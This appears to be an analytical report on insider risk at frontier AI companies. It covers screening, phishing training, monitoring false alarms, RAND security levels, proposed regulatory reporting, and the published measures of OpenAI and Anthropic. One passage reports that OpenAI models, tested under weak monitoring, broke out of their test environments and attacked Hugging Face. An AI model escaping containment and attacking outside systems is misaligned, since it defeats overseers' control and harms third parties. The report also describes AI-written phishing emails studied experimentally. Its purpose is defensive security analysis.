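The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) describes a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees, ten of whom are spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 innocent employees. Raising the threshold for failing would cut that number to about 40, but eight of the ten spies would then pass. These figures assume a more accurate test than the council thought realistic for screening. The council called the overall evidence on accuracy "scanty and scientifically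 weak".

The polygraph works better when investigators ask about a particular event than when they screen employees. The National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002) explains that questions about a particular event separate lies from truth at rates well above chance, though far from perfectly. A theft suspect knows exactly which theft the examiner means, but in screening the examiner has to ask whether someone has ever done anything of the kind, and an honest employee may react out of worry about a minor lapse.

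Passing a polygraph can also give false reassurance. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold the names of agents to Moscow, passed two while he was spying.

The Energy Department, which runs America's nuclear weapons laboratories, later reduced its polygraph screening programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. This spares many innocent people the test, but it makes a failed test more informative only if spies are more common among the employees still tested than in the original group.

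US law bars most private employers from using polygraphs for general screening, so AI companies are unlikely to adopt them. Psychological questionnaires are a possible substitute, but there is less evidence for them. In a study for the Defense Department, PERSEREC reviewed the unclassified literature and interviewed nine specialists. Those methods can't measure how many future insiders a questionnaire would catch.

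### Phishing training

Organisations rely on training to protect unwitting insiders, who are not practising any deception that a polygraph could detect. Many companies send their staff fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses the most careful large trial of this method, in which 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health each received eight fake emails during 2023.

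The hospital system randomly divided its staff into five groups of about 3,950. Four groups received different lessons after clicking on a lure, either static pages or interactive exercises. The fifth, the control group, saw only an error message. The control group matters because some lures work far better than others. About 2% of recipients clicked on an email about their Outlook password, while 31% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. If an organisation without a control group sent its most effective lures first, click rates would fall later even if the training were useless.

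On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The researchers also found no link between clicking and how recently people had taken the compulsory annual security course. By the end, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once, up from about 10% after the first month, so many people who avoided the early emails clicked on a later one.

The training had a weak effect partly because people hardly looked at the lessons. Three-quarters spent a minute or less on them, and a third closed the page immediately, according to UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*. People who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on a later phishing email, but they had chosen to finish it, so they may have been more careful to begin with.

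An earlier trial had even worse results. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) found that 801 people who were offered voluntary training fell for at least two fake emails, compared with 647 who weren't offered it. The training may have made people feel safer than they were.

By contrast, *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), a study of more than 1,300 employees and over 13,000 fake emails, reports that susceptibility fell by 52% within six to eight months of continuous training. The researchers acknowledge that their design did not rule out other explanations. Around 70% of people who clicked once did not click again, compared with 54% in San Diego, where the figure included people who had received no training. The San Diego study deserves more weight because it was larger and had an untrained control group, though a programme with faster feedback and more engaged staff might well do better.

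The newer study also found that new employees made up less than 10% of the workforce during hiring periods but accounted for about a quarter of successful phishing. AI companies that grow quickly or bring in new testers for each model always have many new people.

An intelligence service needs only one employee to click a phishing link. If it writes to ten employees and each has an independent 10% chance of clicking, which was typical in San Diego, the chance that at least one clicks is 65%. Training that reduces each person's chance by 1.7 percentage points lowers that figure to 58%. Since the attacker would still succeed more often than not, it makes more sense to limit what one stolen account can reach, or to require hardware keys, than to count on nobody making a mistake.

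AI has made personalized messages much less work to write. In a 2024 experiment, Fred Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues used language models to research 101 volunteers online and write emails tailored to them. Of those who received a fully automated email, 54% clicked on the link, the same share as for emails written by human experts. The rate was 56% for AI-written emails that a person had improved, and 12% for a generic phishing email. With 101 people divided into four groups, the samples were too small for the differences between the three tailored versions to mean much, but the gap between those and the generic email is large. The experiment also used 2024 models, and a researcher's publications, talks and co-authors would give a newer model plenty of material.

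### Behavioural monitoring

Monitoring software checks logs of employees' computer activity for unusual behaviour, such as large downloads, searches outside someone's normal work, or access in the middle of the night. Nobody knows how well these systems find real spies, although vendors and academics often report high accuracy. To measure the share of insiders that a monitor catches, an organisation would need to know about the ones it missed.

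Researchers therefore often use synthetic data. Carnegie Mellon created the most widely used collection. A computer program generates months of logins, emails and file transfers for an imaginary company, then adds scripted insiders. One popular version has 70 insiders among 1,000 employees, a far higher rate than any real employer is likely to have. A later version has five among 4,000, which is more realistic but leaves very few examples to test on.

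The small number of scripts is a bigger problem than the proportions. A system may learn to recognise a particular scripted story, such as someone visiting job websites and then copying files to a memory stick, and miss an engineer who reads one extra design document a day. The simulated innocent employees also probably behave more predictably than real AI researchers, who start new projects at short notice, move enormous files and work at three in the morning before a launch.

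MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, has come closer to real conditions by asking participants to play benign, malicious and "super malicious" roles (MITRE, 2024). Sensors recorded their computer activity during the week of the task and the weeks before and after it. The team gathered over 10 terabytes of data, including clipboard use, printing, messages and web browsing, and interviewed participants about their decisions. It identified many suspicious patterns in how people searched for and collected information. These patterns are useful for designing a monitor, but they don't provide an error rate for a working one. Volunteers who play thieves for a week also don't face the fear or the consequences that would make real thieves cautious.

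Colleagues can notice things that logs don't contain. In a study of attacks on financial companies, someone else had specific information about the insider's plans or activities in 31% of cases. A co-worker was among those who knew in 64% of those cases, or about 20% of all the attacks. But MITRE's *Economic Espionage*, an experiment on how employees respond to signs of an insider, found that at most 39% reported them. Together, these results suggest that co-workers' reports would have warned of at most about 8% of the attacks on financial companies. This is a rough estimate, because the studies looked at different workplaces and different signs.

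### What an alarm means

Even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms if there are few malicious insiders. Their share of the people monitored, called the base rate, is low. *Reducing data exfiltration by malicious insiders*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls malicious insider activity "relatively rare" but gives no number.

Suppose three of a company's 3,000 employees are secretly helping an outside party. The company's monitor flags 80% of such people and 1% of innocent ones. Both rates are invented, and a monitor used on real AI staff may do worse.

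- Of the 3 compromised employees, the monitor flags 3 × 0.80 = 2.4 on average.
- Of the 2,997 innocent employees, it flags 2,997 × 0.01 ≈ 30.
- The share of flags that are right is 2.4 ÷ (2.4 + 30) ≈ 7%.

A flag raises the chance that someone is compromised from 0.1% to about 7%. That justifies a closer look, but about 93% of the people flagged have done nothing wrong. If the company monitored only the 50 people who can copy model weights, and they were no more likely than others to be compromised, there would be fewer false alarms in total, but each alarm would be just as likely to be false.

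A second check can help a great deal if it is independent of the first, meaning that whatever caused the first false alarm doesn't make a second one more likely. Applying it only to the people the first check flagged gives the following results.

| Second check | Compromised people still flagged | Innocent people still flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 30 | 7% |
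| Independent; flags 80% of compromised and 1% of innocent people | 1.9 | 0.3 | 86% |
| Independent; flags 80% and 10% | 1.9 | 3 | 39% |
| Not independent; flags 80% and 50% | 1.9 | 15 | 11% |

The last row shows what a company might get if it bought two monitors that read the same logs. Both would flag an engineer who downloads many files the night before a deadline. Asking the engineer's project lead whether the work required those files would be a much better second check because it draws on different information, unless the lead is complicit.

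The second check also misses some compromised employees. Together, the two catch 64% of them (0.8 × 0.8), so on average about one of the three goes undetected, compared with 0.6 when the company uses only the monitor. A company could instead investigate anyone flagged by either check. If it applied two independent checks to everybody, each catching 80% of compromised employees and wrongly flagging 1% of innocent ones, it would catch 96% of the compromised employees but have about 60 innocent people to investigate.

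The number of innocent employees flagged also depends on how often the monitor runs. If it makes independent errors each month at the same 1% rate, it will flag about 11% of innocent employees at least once in a year (1 − 0.99¹²), or roughly 340 people. A company that permanently held these flags against employees would soon distrust a large part of its staff.

A flag should therefore only start an inquiry. The company can begin discreetly and with little effort by finding out whether the person's work explains the activity, looking at older logs, and checking whether someone else was using the account. If the flag concerns access to something as valuable as model weights, the company can also pause that access during the inquiry without accusing anyone. Firing or confronting people because of a flag alone would mostly hurt innocent employees, and the critical-path cases suggest that it could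 push a troubled employee towards doing harm.

Google made the opposite mistake when it accepted Ding's explanation for his late upload. Most people who give such an explanation are probably telling the truth, but Google could have checked his against its older logs.

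## What published standards ask of an insider-risk programme

An insider-risk programme sets out in advance who receives an alarm, which records they may open and what happens to the employee while they investigate. A company can't investigate discreetly unless it has already made these decisions. Governments and researchers have published a good deal about what such a programme should contain, but little of it binds AI developers.

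### Binding rules and advice

The most detailed American rules protect classified information. Executive Order 13587, which President Obama signed in 2011 after Manning's leak to WikiLeaks, requires federal agencies that use classified computer networks to run a programme for detecting and preventing insider threats. Minimum standards issued in 2012 require agencies to train staff and monitor activity on those networks. Companies that handle classified information have similar duties under the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual. They must appoint a senior official for insider threats, train cleared employees every year, and report worrying information about those employees to the government. An AI company with classified contracts must do this for the people working on those contracts. Its commercial models aren't normally classified, so the rules don't cover an engineer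 who can copy the models' weights.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, do cover commercial models. Both require large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models. As Delaney and colleagues point out, neither law sets a minimum standard for the framework, so each company largely decides how much to commit to on insider risk.

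In Europe, the AI Act is binding, and developers can sign the code of practice as one way to comply with it. Those that don't sign have to show compliance by other means. Signatories commit to protecting against insider threats, including through background checks on staff and contractors who could access unreleased model weights. They must also describe all their security measures to the European AI Office.

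Britain's NPSA guidance and RAND's two sets of security levels, one for weights and one for algorithmic insights, are advisory. Each RAND level is meant to stop attackers of the same number on the five-point scale described earlier, and includes everything in the levels below it. The table shows the main personnel measures.

| Level | Weights | Algorithmic insights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic security training for new staff | Confidentiality agreements that explicitly cover insights |
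| 2 | Regular training; fake phishing attacks | Informal need-to-know sharing; exit procedures |
| 3 | Insider-risk programme; caps on access; two approvals for sensitive code | Formal compartments; screening of new staff; monitoring of behaviour |
| 4 | Occasional tests of employees' integrity; vetting of investors | Two-person access to the top secrets; travel and relationship rules |
| 5 | Supervised physical access for everyone; protection for key staff | Security-cleared staff; no remote work; nobody in two top compartments |

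Level 2 for model weights does not cover insiders, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company that reaches Level 2 may have good passwords, encrypted disks and guarded data centres, but no real defence against an engineer who decides to take the weights.

### Checks before hiring

At level 3 for weights, the company runs background checks on all employees. Those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems go through extensive screening every six months. The insight levels also introduce screening at level 3, but only for relevant roles, such as security staff and researchers who work with many secret techniques. For American classified work, the government investigates the person and grants the clearance.

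Under NPSA's approach, an employer first works out how much harm someone in each role could do, then chooses the checks for that role. This would probably mean stricter checks for a little-known systems administrator than for a famous researcher who has no access to weights.

A background check can expose an applicant with a false degree or a record of theft. The six-monthly repeat matters because the first check can't identify the larger group who join in good faith and change later. It might find a new debt or an undeclared company, though it is less likely to find a grievance.

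A well-prepared agent planted by a state may pass both. According to RAND, a state can train agents long before it picks an employer to target, because many organisations select candidates by similar criteria. Such an agent may have a real degree, real references and no debts.

### Need-to-know access

Once hired, a researcher needs access to some secrets and not to others. For weights, RAND puts numbers on this at level 3:

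- At most 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a system that limits how much data comes out.
- At most 50 may work with the weights directly, on a computer cut off from every network.
- At most 20 may make copies.

Access expires unless people renew it. The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

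Limits on output can partly replace limits on people. RAND suggests a quota of one gigabyte a month for each approved researcher. At that rate, one person would need about 83 years to take a one-terabyte model. But a compressed or partial copy may work almost as well, so RAND advises companies to assume that the useful part is at least ten times smaller. One person could then take it in a little over eight years, and 100 people, or a hacker with all 100 accounts, could take it in a month. RAND also suggests keeping all output below 1% of the weights' size per year, which for this model is ten gigabytes. That is less than a single researcher's yearly quota, so a company couldn't adopt both figures.

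Output limits don't protect a technique that can be described in two sentences. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore organise their levels around compartmentalisation. At level 2, managers by habit share sensitive research only with teams that need it. At level 3, the company defines compartments, gives each a meaningless codeword, keeps a list of who may enter, and has its systems enforce the list. At level 4, each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an administrator who controls one team's servers still can't read another team's files. At level 5, the most sensitive compartments have separate buildings, staff and suppliers.

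Companies can choose their own boundaries. For example, a company might separate new model designs from the processing of training data, or techniques that improve models generally from those specific to dangerous capabilities.

Compartmentalisation limits the harm from every kind of insider, including someone who talks too freely at a conference, because it reduces what each person knows and could give away. It doesn't protect the secrets they still know. Suppose an intelligence service has a 30% chance of recruiting someone in each of five compartments, independently. It has an 83% chance of getting into at least one (1 − 0.7⁵) and a 0.2% chance of getting into all five (0.3⁵). Compartmentalisation therefore helps a lot if the secrets are valuable only together, but only a little if the service wants a single technique and will keep trying until it reaches the right compartment.

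### A second person's approval

Level 3 is the first to require two-person authorisation for weights. At least two people must approve a change to sensitive code, and several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, must approve each full copy of the weights. RAND warns that the rule is worthless if engineers can get around it, for example by using a command to force a change through or by opening the files directly.

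Level 4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours before changes to the code that controls access to the weights take effect. Without the delay, someone who had broken into several employees' computers could propose a change and approve it overnight. Two-person access to insights begins at level 4 and applies only to the most sensitive material. Level 5 also applies the two-person rule when staff carry data between compartments.

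Requiring a second person's approval protects against anyone acting alone, whether they are malicious, recruited or planted, and against an outsider with one stolen account. It fails if the approver is an accomplice or doesn't read what they approve, which is likely when they handle dozens of requests a day. It also can't prevent a researcher from revealing in conversation something they learned through authorised access.

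### Monitoring

American agencies must monitor activity on classified networks. At level 1 of its advice on protecting model weights, RAND recommends that a company log which account accessed the weights and when. At level 2, the company records every sensitive interaction in a log that nobody can edit. At level 3, people review samples of what users do with the weights, and software checks for unusual patterns. The company tells employees that it is watching, hoping to deter them. It may also leave fake weights on a server nobody has reason to open, so that any access sets off an alarm, although RAND notes that many experts consider such traps ineffective.

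The insight levels require closer monitoring of staff at work. Level 3 includes software that learns each user's normal behaviour, limits on copying text and capturing screens, and random checks of desks and devices. At level 4, a security team combines information on building entry, travel, unusual meetings and the content of communications. People in powerful roles must take holidays and rotate duties so that a replacement might notice anything odd.

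These measures are better at detecting a thief who copies files than a trusted researcher who reads only what the job requires and remembers it. One partial answer at level 4 is the canary trap, in which the company gives different groups slightly different versions of a secret, such as a training recipe with one altered setting. If a version turns up outside, the company knows which group it came from. The trap identifies the group only after the loss, and only if the company sees the stolen version. The company also has to make sure that no team trains a model with the altered setting.

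### Travel, contacts and approaches from strangers

People with American security clearances must report foreign travel and close, continuing contact with foreign nationals. Staff at AI companies have no such general duty. At level 3 for weights, training covers how to recognise and report an approach. Stricter rules apply at level 4 for insights, where staff need approval for travel to risky places, disclose relationships that could expose them to pressure, and submit papers and posts for review if they might touch on secrets. At level 5 the company may forbid some trips and ask people to live on or next to the site.

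Reporting works best for an honest employee who is in the early stages of being recruited as a spy and has not yet done anything they want to hide. A plant or a willing spy will not report their handler.

Even an honest employee may not realise there is anything to report. RAND explains that recruiters can hide whom they work for and fit their story to the target's beliefs. Someone who wants AI progress to slow might meet a recruiter posing as a campaigner with a plan to slow it, and someone who wants more openness might meet one posing as a journalist. Training that tells staff to watch for foreign spies would prepare them badly for either approach. A simpler rule is to report anyone who asks for restricted information, whatever reason they give.

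Colleagues can also report worrying behaviour. In a Defense Department study that RAND cites, people had noticed such behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking information out.

### Confidential help

A researcher who has received a threat, or has already done a stranger a small favour, needs to be able to tell someone without immediately losing their job. RAND's advice is least developed on this point. From level 2 up, its security levels for insights include protection for people who report security concerns, but the measures listed for weights and insights don't include help with debts, illness or a dispute with a manager. RAND does refer companies to a guide from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, that recommends supporting employees in difficulty. British guidance also places more emphasis on line managers, who often notice such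 problems first.

Support is most useful for someone under pressure who hasn't yet caused harm, and for an employee who made a mistake and regrets it. It will not change the mind of a committed spy, and it may do little for a convinced ideological insider, who doesn't feel in need of help.

RAND advises that at level 2, reporting a lost device should be easy and blameless. But at level 3, it says the company may warn staff that it will aggressively prosecute tampering with sensitive files, even if the cause was negligence. This warning could deter a thief, but it could also give an extortionist more leverage over someone who copied a file as a favour, because that person would have good reason to expect prosecution if they confessed. A company would do better to threaten prosecution for deliberate theft and promise leniency to people who quickly report their own mistakes.

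### Investigation

American agencies must combine information from their personnel, security and counterintelligence offices, because each may hold only a small part of what is relevant. Cleared contractors must report adverse information about their employees to the government, but not rumour or innuendo. NPSA treats investigation and discipline as part of a personnel-security programme, which helps keep managers from improvising when they suspect someone.

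RAND's levels contain much more about finding suspicious activity than about treating the suspect fairly. At level 4 for insights, a designated security team reviews significant deviations from normal behaviour. The benchmark doesn't specify how much evidence the team needs before it questions someone, or when it should clear them, so a company has to write these rules itself.

An investigation can catch any kind of insider who leaves evidence. It can also tell an unwitting insider from a malicious one, which an automatic alarm can't do. It is weakest against leaks through conversation, where there may be no evidence beyond the suspicion.

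### Departure

Formal exit procedures begin at level 2 for insights, one level before a full insider programme. When an employee leaves, the company promptly closes their accounts and revokes their building access, collects their devices, asks them to confirm that no company data remains in their personal accounts, and reminds them of their confidentiality agreements. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have good reason to introduce these procedures early, because they cost little and former employees are easy targets.

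Closing accounts stops a dismissed administrator from returning to damage the systems. The signed confirmation is a much weaker safeguard. Ding gave Google a similar assurance shortly before he resigned, while his personal account still held the files. An exit procedure cannot remove what a researcher remembers, so access limits in the preceding years matter more for protecting that knowledge. For the same reason, Level 5 imposes a cooling-off period, where appropriate, on people who move between the most sensitive compartments within the company.

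### One researcher at two levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues follow a single request through all their levels. Dr Chen, a fictional researcher at an AI company, is choosing data for future training. Another team has a secret recipe that trains models with much less computing power, and she needs to know how its efficiency depends on the data. Suppose she also uses an unreleased model at work, and the company protects weights and insights at the same level.

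| Part of the day | Level 2 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting work | Logs in on a company laptop with a hardware key | Leaves her phone outside and enters an isolated building |
| Using the unreleased model | From the office, or remotely through a protected connection | Only inside the secure site |
| Getting help with code | May use an outside AI assistant if company policy allows | May use only assistants that run locally |
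| Asking about the recipe | Asks her manager, who contacts the other team's leader | Sends a request through an office that can't see technical content |
| Receiving the answer | Gets a summary from the team leader | Waits for two researchers to write a summary, a security officer to review it and two people to deliver it |
| Going home | Takes the laptop with her | Passes through a search and does no sensitive work at home |
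| Attending a conference | Goes, with training on what not to discuss | Needs a security review and senior approval, and may have to stay away |

At both levels Dr Chen gets a summary, because she doesn't need the recipe itself, but an attacker would gain less at level 5. At level 2, someone who took over her account would get her team's material and anything others had shared with her, but a hacker who took over the company's central systems might well get the recipe too. At level 5, her team has no digital connection to the team working on the recipe, and she doesn't know who is on that team. An intelligence service that recruited her would have to start again with someone else to get the recipe.

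RAND gives no figures for the delay. Suppose an answer takes one working day at level 2 and five at level 5. If the researcher's question leads to three more, each depending on the previous answer, she finishes in four working days at level 2 and four weeks at level 5. The loss may be greater, because she can no longer discover by chance that a colleague in another compartment has already solved the same problem. If a system breaks down, the company may have to leave it down, since level 5 puts security ahead of keeping systems running.

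Much of this begins at level 4, including the ban on personal devices in certain areas, the search on leaving and the restrictions on AI assistants. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect level 3 to cause noticeable friction and levels 4 and 5 to change how the whole organisation works. Their experts mostly agreed that the high levels were costly but disagreed about whether protecting the secrets was worth it. People from intelligence backgrounds considered some physical measures essential, such as soundproofing and shielded rooms, but people from traditional cybersecurity doubted their value.

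RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve security level 5, the highest in its framework, for model weights, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Gekker and colleagues list vetting adapted to sensitive AI work among the priorities for governments and companies.

A company doesn't have to put everyone under the same regime. It could protect its weights at level 4 and most of its techniques at level 2, and keep the strictest compartments for a few secrets that would do the most damage if leaked. Dr Chen's four weeks would not be worth it for a technique that competitors will publish in two months, but could be for one that will stay secret for years, or for details of how to make a model more capable in biology.

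### What developers would tell regulators

Outsiders can't tell from a published framework whether a company follows any of these steps. In April 2026, Delaney and colleagues proposed a common format for reports on the risks of internal AI use, meant to suit the Californian, New York and European rules. The section on insiders goes well beyond what those rules clearly require. It asks the company to argue that internal use adds little risk beyond that of public AI systems, using three kinds of evidence:

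- **Means.** How much more an insider could do with the internal model than with public ones, for example in designing a biological weapon, and whether the model refuses harmful requests from authorised staff.
- **Motive.** How the company vets people for high-risk roles, how often staff break security rules, how it handles worrying behaviour, and, where the law allows, how many people it flagged.
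- **Opportunity.** How many employees and contractors can use the model, retrain it, copy its weights or use a version with reduced safeguards. The company would also describe its monitoring, approval rules, training, confidential channels for people who think someone is targeting them, and tests that simulate an insider working with an intelligence service.

A developer would report every three months, and within 14 days if a new model or an incident undermined its earlier argument. The report would also set out the best arguments against the developer's own conclusions.

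The insider section would go to the regulator in a confidential annex, because an employee who knew what sets off an alarm could stay below the threshold, and one who knew the vetting criteria could prepare for them. For the same reason, companies rarely publish the results of penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in. Delaney and colleagues think reports on misbehaving AI systems are better suited to public summaries.

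This reasoning is strong for alarm thresholds and weaker for broad facts. A company could probably say in public that it rescreens people with access to weights, or that two people must approve each copy, without helping a thief much. The exact number of people who can make copies is more sensitive, since a recruiter who learned that the number was small would know there were few people to target. The annex would become a target for intelligence services, so the regulator would need good security and an insider-risk programme of its own.

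Some of the proposed evidence would also be hard to interpret. Delaney and colleagues count a low number of flagged employees in a company's favour if its vetting is thorough and its deterrence is strong. But even good monitoring flags some honest staff, so a company that reports no flags may be doing very little monitoring. The regulator would need to know how many people the company monitors, what it looks for, and how often it catches testers who pretend to steal something.

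## What AI companies are known to do with their own staff

Companies have good reason to keep details of their insider-risk programmes confidential, as Delaney and colleagues argue, so they may have measures that nobody outside has heard of. Public information comes from company statements, which tend to list controls without their results; press reports, which rely heavily on unnamed employees; and a few former employees who speak under their own names. The unnamed employees may see only one part of the company, and former employees' knowledge goes out of date.

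### OpenAI

OpenAI trains its staff to expect spies in ordinary places, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint and based on people familiar with the sessions. The company was already holding them before Alfozan's arrest. In one scenario, a stranger with a child keeps turning up at a San Francisco playground, makes small talk with an employee who is also there with a child, and asks about the employee's work. OpenAI also warns that outsiders may offer money, listen in cafés or try to seduce employees. To illustrate seduction, it tells a story about an American diplomat in Russia in which foreign spies sent a blonde woman to his hotel room with champagne, then a red-haired woman when he declined, and then a young man.

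OpenAI tells employees not to wear its logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transport, and to wipe whiteboards after use in case someone has recruited the kitchen or cleaning staff. Staff at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings about spies.

These rules take little effort to follow. Wiping a whiteboard protects against anyone who enters the room later, but not against a colleague who is recording the meeting. The reported scenarios also mostly concern approaches by outsiders, while most of the recent spies Herbig studied volunteered. People may remember a story about a playground longer than the web pages that hospital staff in San Diego closed after a few seconds, but no public figures show whether OpenAI's training changes behaviour.

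OpenAI has also employed specialists in insider risk. By January 2024 it was advertising for an investigator, according to MSPoweruser's *OpenAI now hires investigators to crack down on leakers from inside*. The job involved designing warning indicators, investigating discreetly with the legal and personnel departments, and helping to stop data from leaving the company. Applicants had to know software that analyses users' behaviour, so OpenAI was evidently monitoring staff activity or planning to. The company later dismissed members of its insider-risk team and confirmed to The Information that the team had changed, according to Zafar's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*. It is unclear how many people left or who took over their work. In October 2026, a spokesperson told the Journal that OpenAI's security team had experience in insider risk and physical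 security, but that statement does not show how large the team was.

Press reports differ on how much an OpenAI employee can see. While the company was developing its o1 model, only selected employees could discuss the project, and only in some parts of the office, according to Ferra.ru's *OpenAI усилила меры безопасности на фоне угроз шпионажа*. The same article describes fingerprint scans at some doors, critical systems kept offline, and a rule requiring permission for any internet connection. But the five people who spoke to Reuters said the shared code repository that Hacktron reached let staff see many unrelated projects. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI guarded a few projects closely and left the rest open to staff. That would also fit the company's reply that its most sensitive work and its weights are elsewhere.

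#### Warnings from employees

Some OpenAI staff complained about security to senior leaders and the board before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to the Reuters report in The Indian Express. Some of them thought management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Five people also said that the company had kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. One of them and OpenAI said the company has since restricted access to sensitive work. Three people said OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools such as sandboxes, the closed environments in which researchers test models, although employees often modified them. OpenAI says it now does such reviews. The complaints may therefore be out of date, and outsiders can't tell how much has changed.

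In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He shared it with some board members after a hacker took details of GPT-4 from the company's internal messages. OpenAI did not tell the FBI about the breach, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The company says the hacker reached only Slack channels open to all staff. But this also supports Aschenbrenner's argument, because it means every employee could evidently read details of GPT-4.

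Aschenbrenner says OpenAI later fired him for political reasons. According to Tech.co's *Why Did OpenAI Keep Its 2023 Hack Secret From The Public?*, OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his departure and disputed his description of its security. Either way, his departure may have made colleagues less willing to raise concerns, and an insider-risk programme depends on staff raising them.

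*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) gives the most specific account of a warning. It describes emails in which two employees told executives that the company wasn't monitoring tests of new models properly. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The reporters saw messages in which the employees raised the alarm, so this is stronger evidence than recollection alone. But the warning was about containing AI systems, and executives who accepted that risk to meet a deadline may have treated the risk from human insiders differently. Employees told the reporters that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its head of information security,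 Dane Stuckey, make many of the daily decisions about security, and that chief executive Sam Altman is not closely involved.

#### Changes since August 2026

OpenAI has assigned many more people to security since the Hugging Face attack. Reuters' sources said Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, took charge of securing the internal systems, and one of them said Sottiaux had reassigned the production engineers in August. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes a "code red" that mobilised more than 250 people to look for weaknesses across hundreds of systems.

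According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026), OpenAI uses its models to look for software flaws and for employees and programs with excessive permissions. The search for excessive permissions is the change most relevant to insiders. AI systems also make the first assessment of almost all security alerts, while people remain responsible for important decisions.

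In early November, after Reuters had asked about the employees' warnings, OpenAI announced another internal "security sprint" in a post reproduced in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*. Researchers from Cathedral Systems, the start-up that said it had broken into Anthropic, will use OpenAI's models to test OpenAI's defences. OpenAI also raised its rewards for reporting flaws to as much as $172,000 for exceptional findings. These measures are mainly useful against hackers, because an employee who is already allowed to read a document doesn't need a software flaw to copy it.

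### Anthropic

Anthropic has published more about its controls than OpenAI has, but nearly all of this information comes from Anthropic itself. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) gives the most detailed description, covering the safeguards introduced with the Claude Opus 4 model. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.

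Anthropic also began to limit how quickly data can leave the systems that hold the weights, though it called these limits preliminary. They resemble the output quotas that RAND suggests. At the time, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related roles, just inside its target range of 5 to 10%. Outside auditors had suggested important improvements to the design, but Anthropic didn't list them.

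#### The insiders it left out

The standard for these safeguards, known as ASL-3, explicitly excluded what Anthropic called sophisticated insiders. The name suggests unusual skill, but the definition depends on access:

- **Basic insider risk** comes from someone who has no access, permanent or temporary, to systems that process model weights.
- **Sophisticated insider risk** comes from someone who has permanent access to those systems or can request temporary access.

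An angry engineer with access to the weights would therefore count as sophisticated, and be excluded, even if they were bad at deception. The standard also excluded anyone working under a foreign state's influence. These exclusions covered the employees an intelligence service would most want to recruit to get the weights.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic broadened the exclusion by amending a footnote that had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). The company described the revision as minor, but it made a large difference for an engineer with access to the weights who steals them without any state's help, because the old wording didn't exclude that person.

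The engineer still faced controls, because the two-person rule applies to anyone who needs the weights. The exclusion meant only that Anthropic didn't claim its controls were enough to stop such a person. In its announcement, Anthropic promised to keep improving its protections against more sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic excluded states that specifically targeted it, including through its employees, because it expected tests to confirm that the model would add little to those states' ability to do harm. This was plausible for Opus 4, since a capable state already has weapons scientists. It was a weaker reason to exclude insiders acting alone, who might sell the weights to a group without such scientists. By June 2026, the reason also no longer held for Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced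 actors with chemical and biological work.

#### Current policy

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends a far higher standard for protection against insiders across the whole industry, but doesn't commit the company to meeting it alone. Once AI can fully automate or greatly accelerate the work of large research teams, Anthropic thinks a developer should be able to argue that even malicious employees with the highest level of access would gain little help in causing a catastrophe. This would probably require compartments, controls or monitoring that restrict everyone, including the chief executive.

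Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide standard alone because the overall risk depends on what other developers do. This argument partly holds for insider risk. If several companies have equally dangerous models, a spy can try the one with the weakest controls, so stricter rules at Anthropic would do less to protect the public. The argument is much weaker when Anthropic's model is well ahead of the others, because a spy couldn't steal an equivalent elsewhere.

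Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026) sets a goal of keeping central records of all the company's critical development work by 1 January 2027 and having AI search them for signs of trouble, including suspicious behaviour by employees. The policy calls such goals public targets, not firm commitments. The plan might catch someone like Ding, whose uploads sat in Google's logs for 19 months before anyone looked. But most of the people it flags would probably be innocent, as the earlier calculation about false alarms showed, so a lot would depend on how the reviewers treat them.

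In 2024 Anthropic gave a non-binding description of measures that included clearance levels for staff, a structured insider-threat programme, fake model weights as traps, and regular sweeps for hidden listening devices. It said many of these were already in place, but the status of some is less certain. Its 2025 account of its safeguards confirms that it uses traps and role-based permissions. The physical measures listed there include office security, monitoring and guest management, but not sweeps for listening devices. The list was only a selection, so Anthropic may do the sweeps as well.

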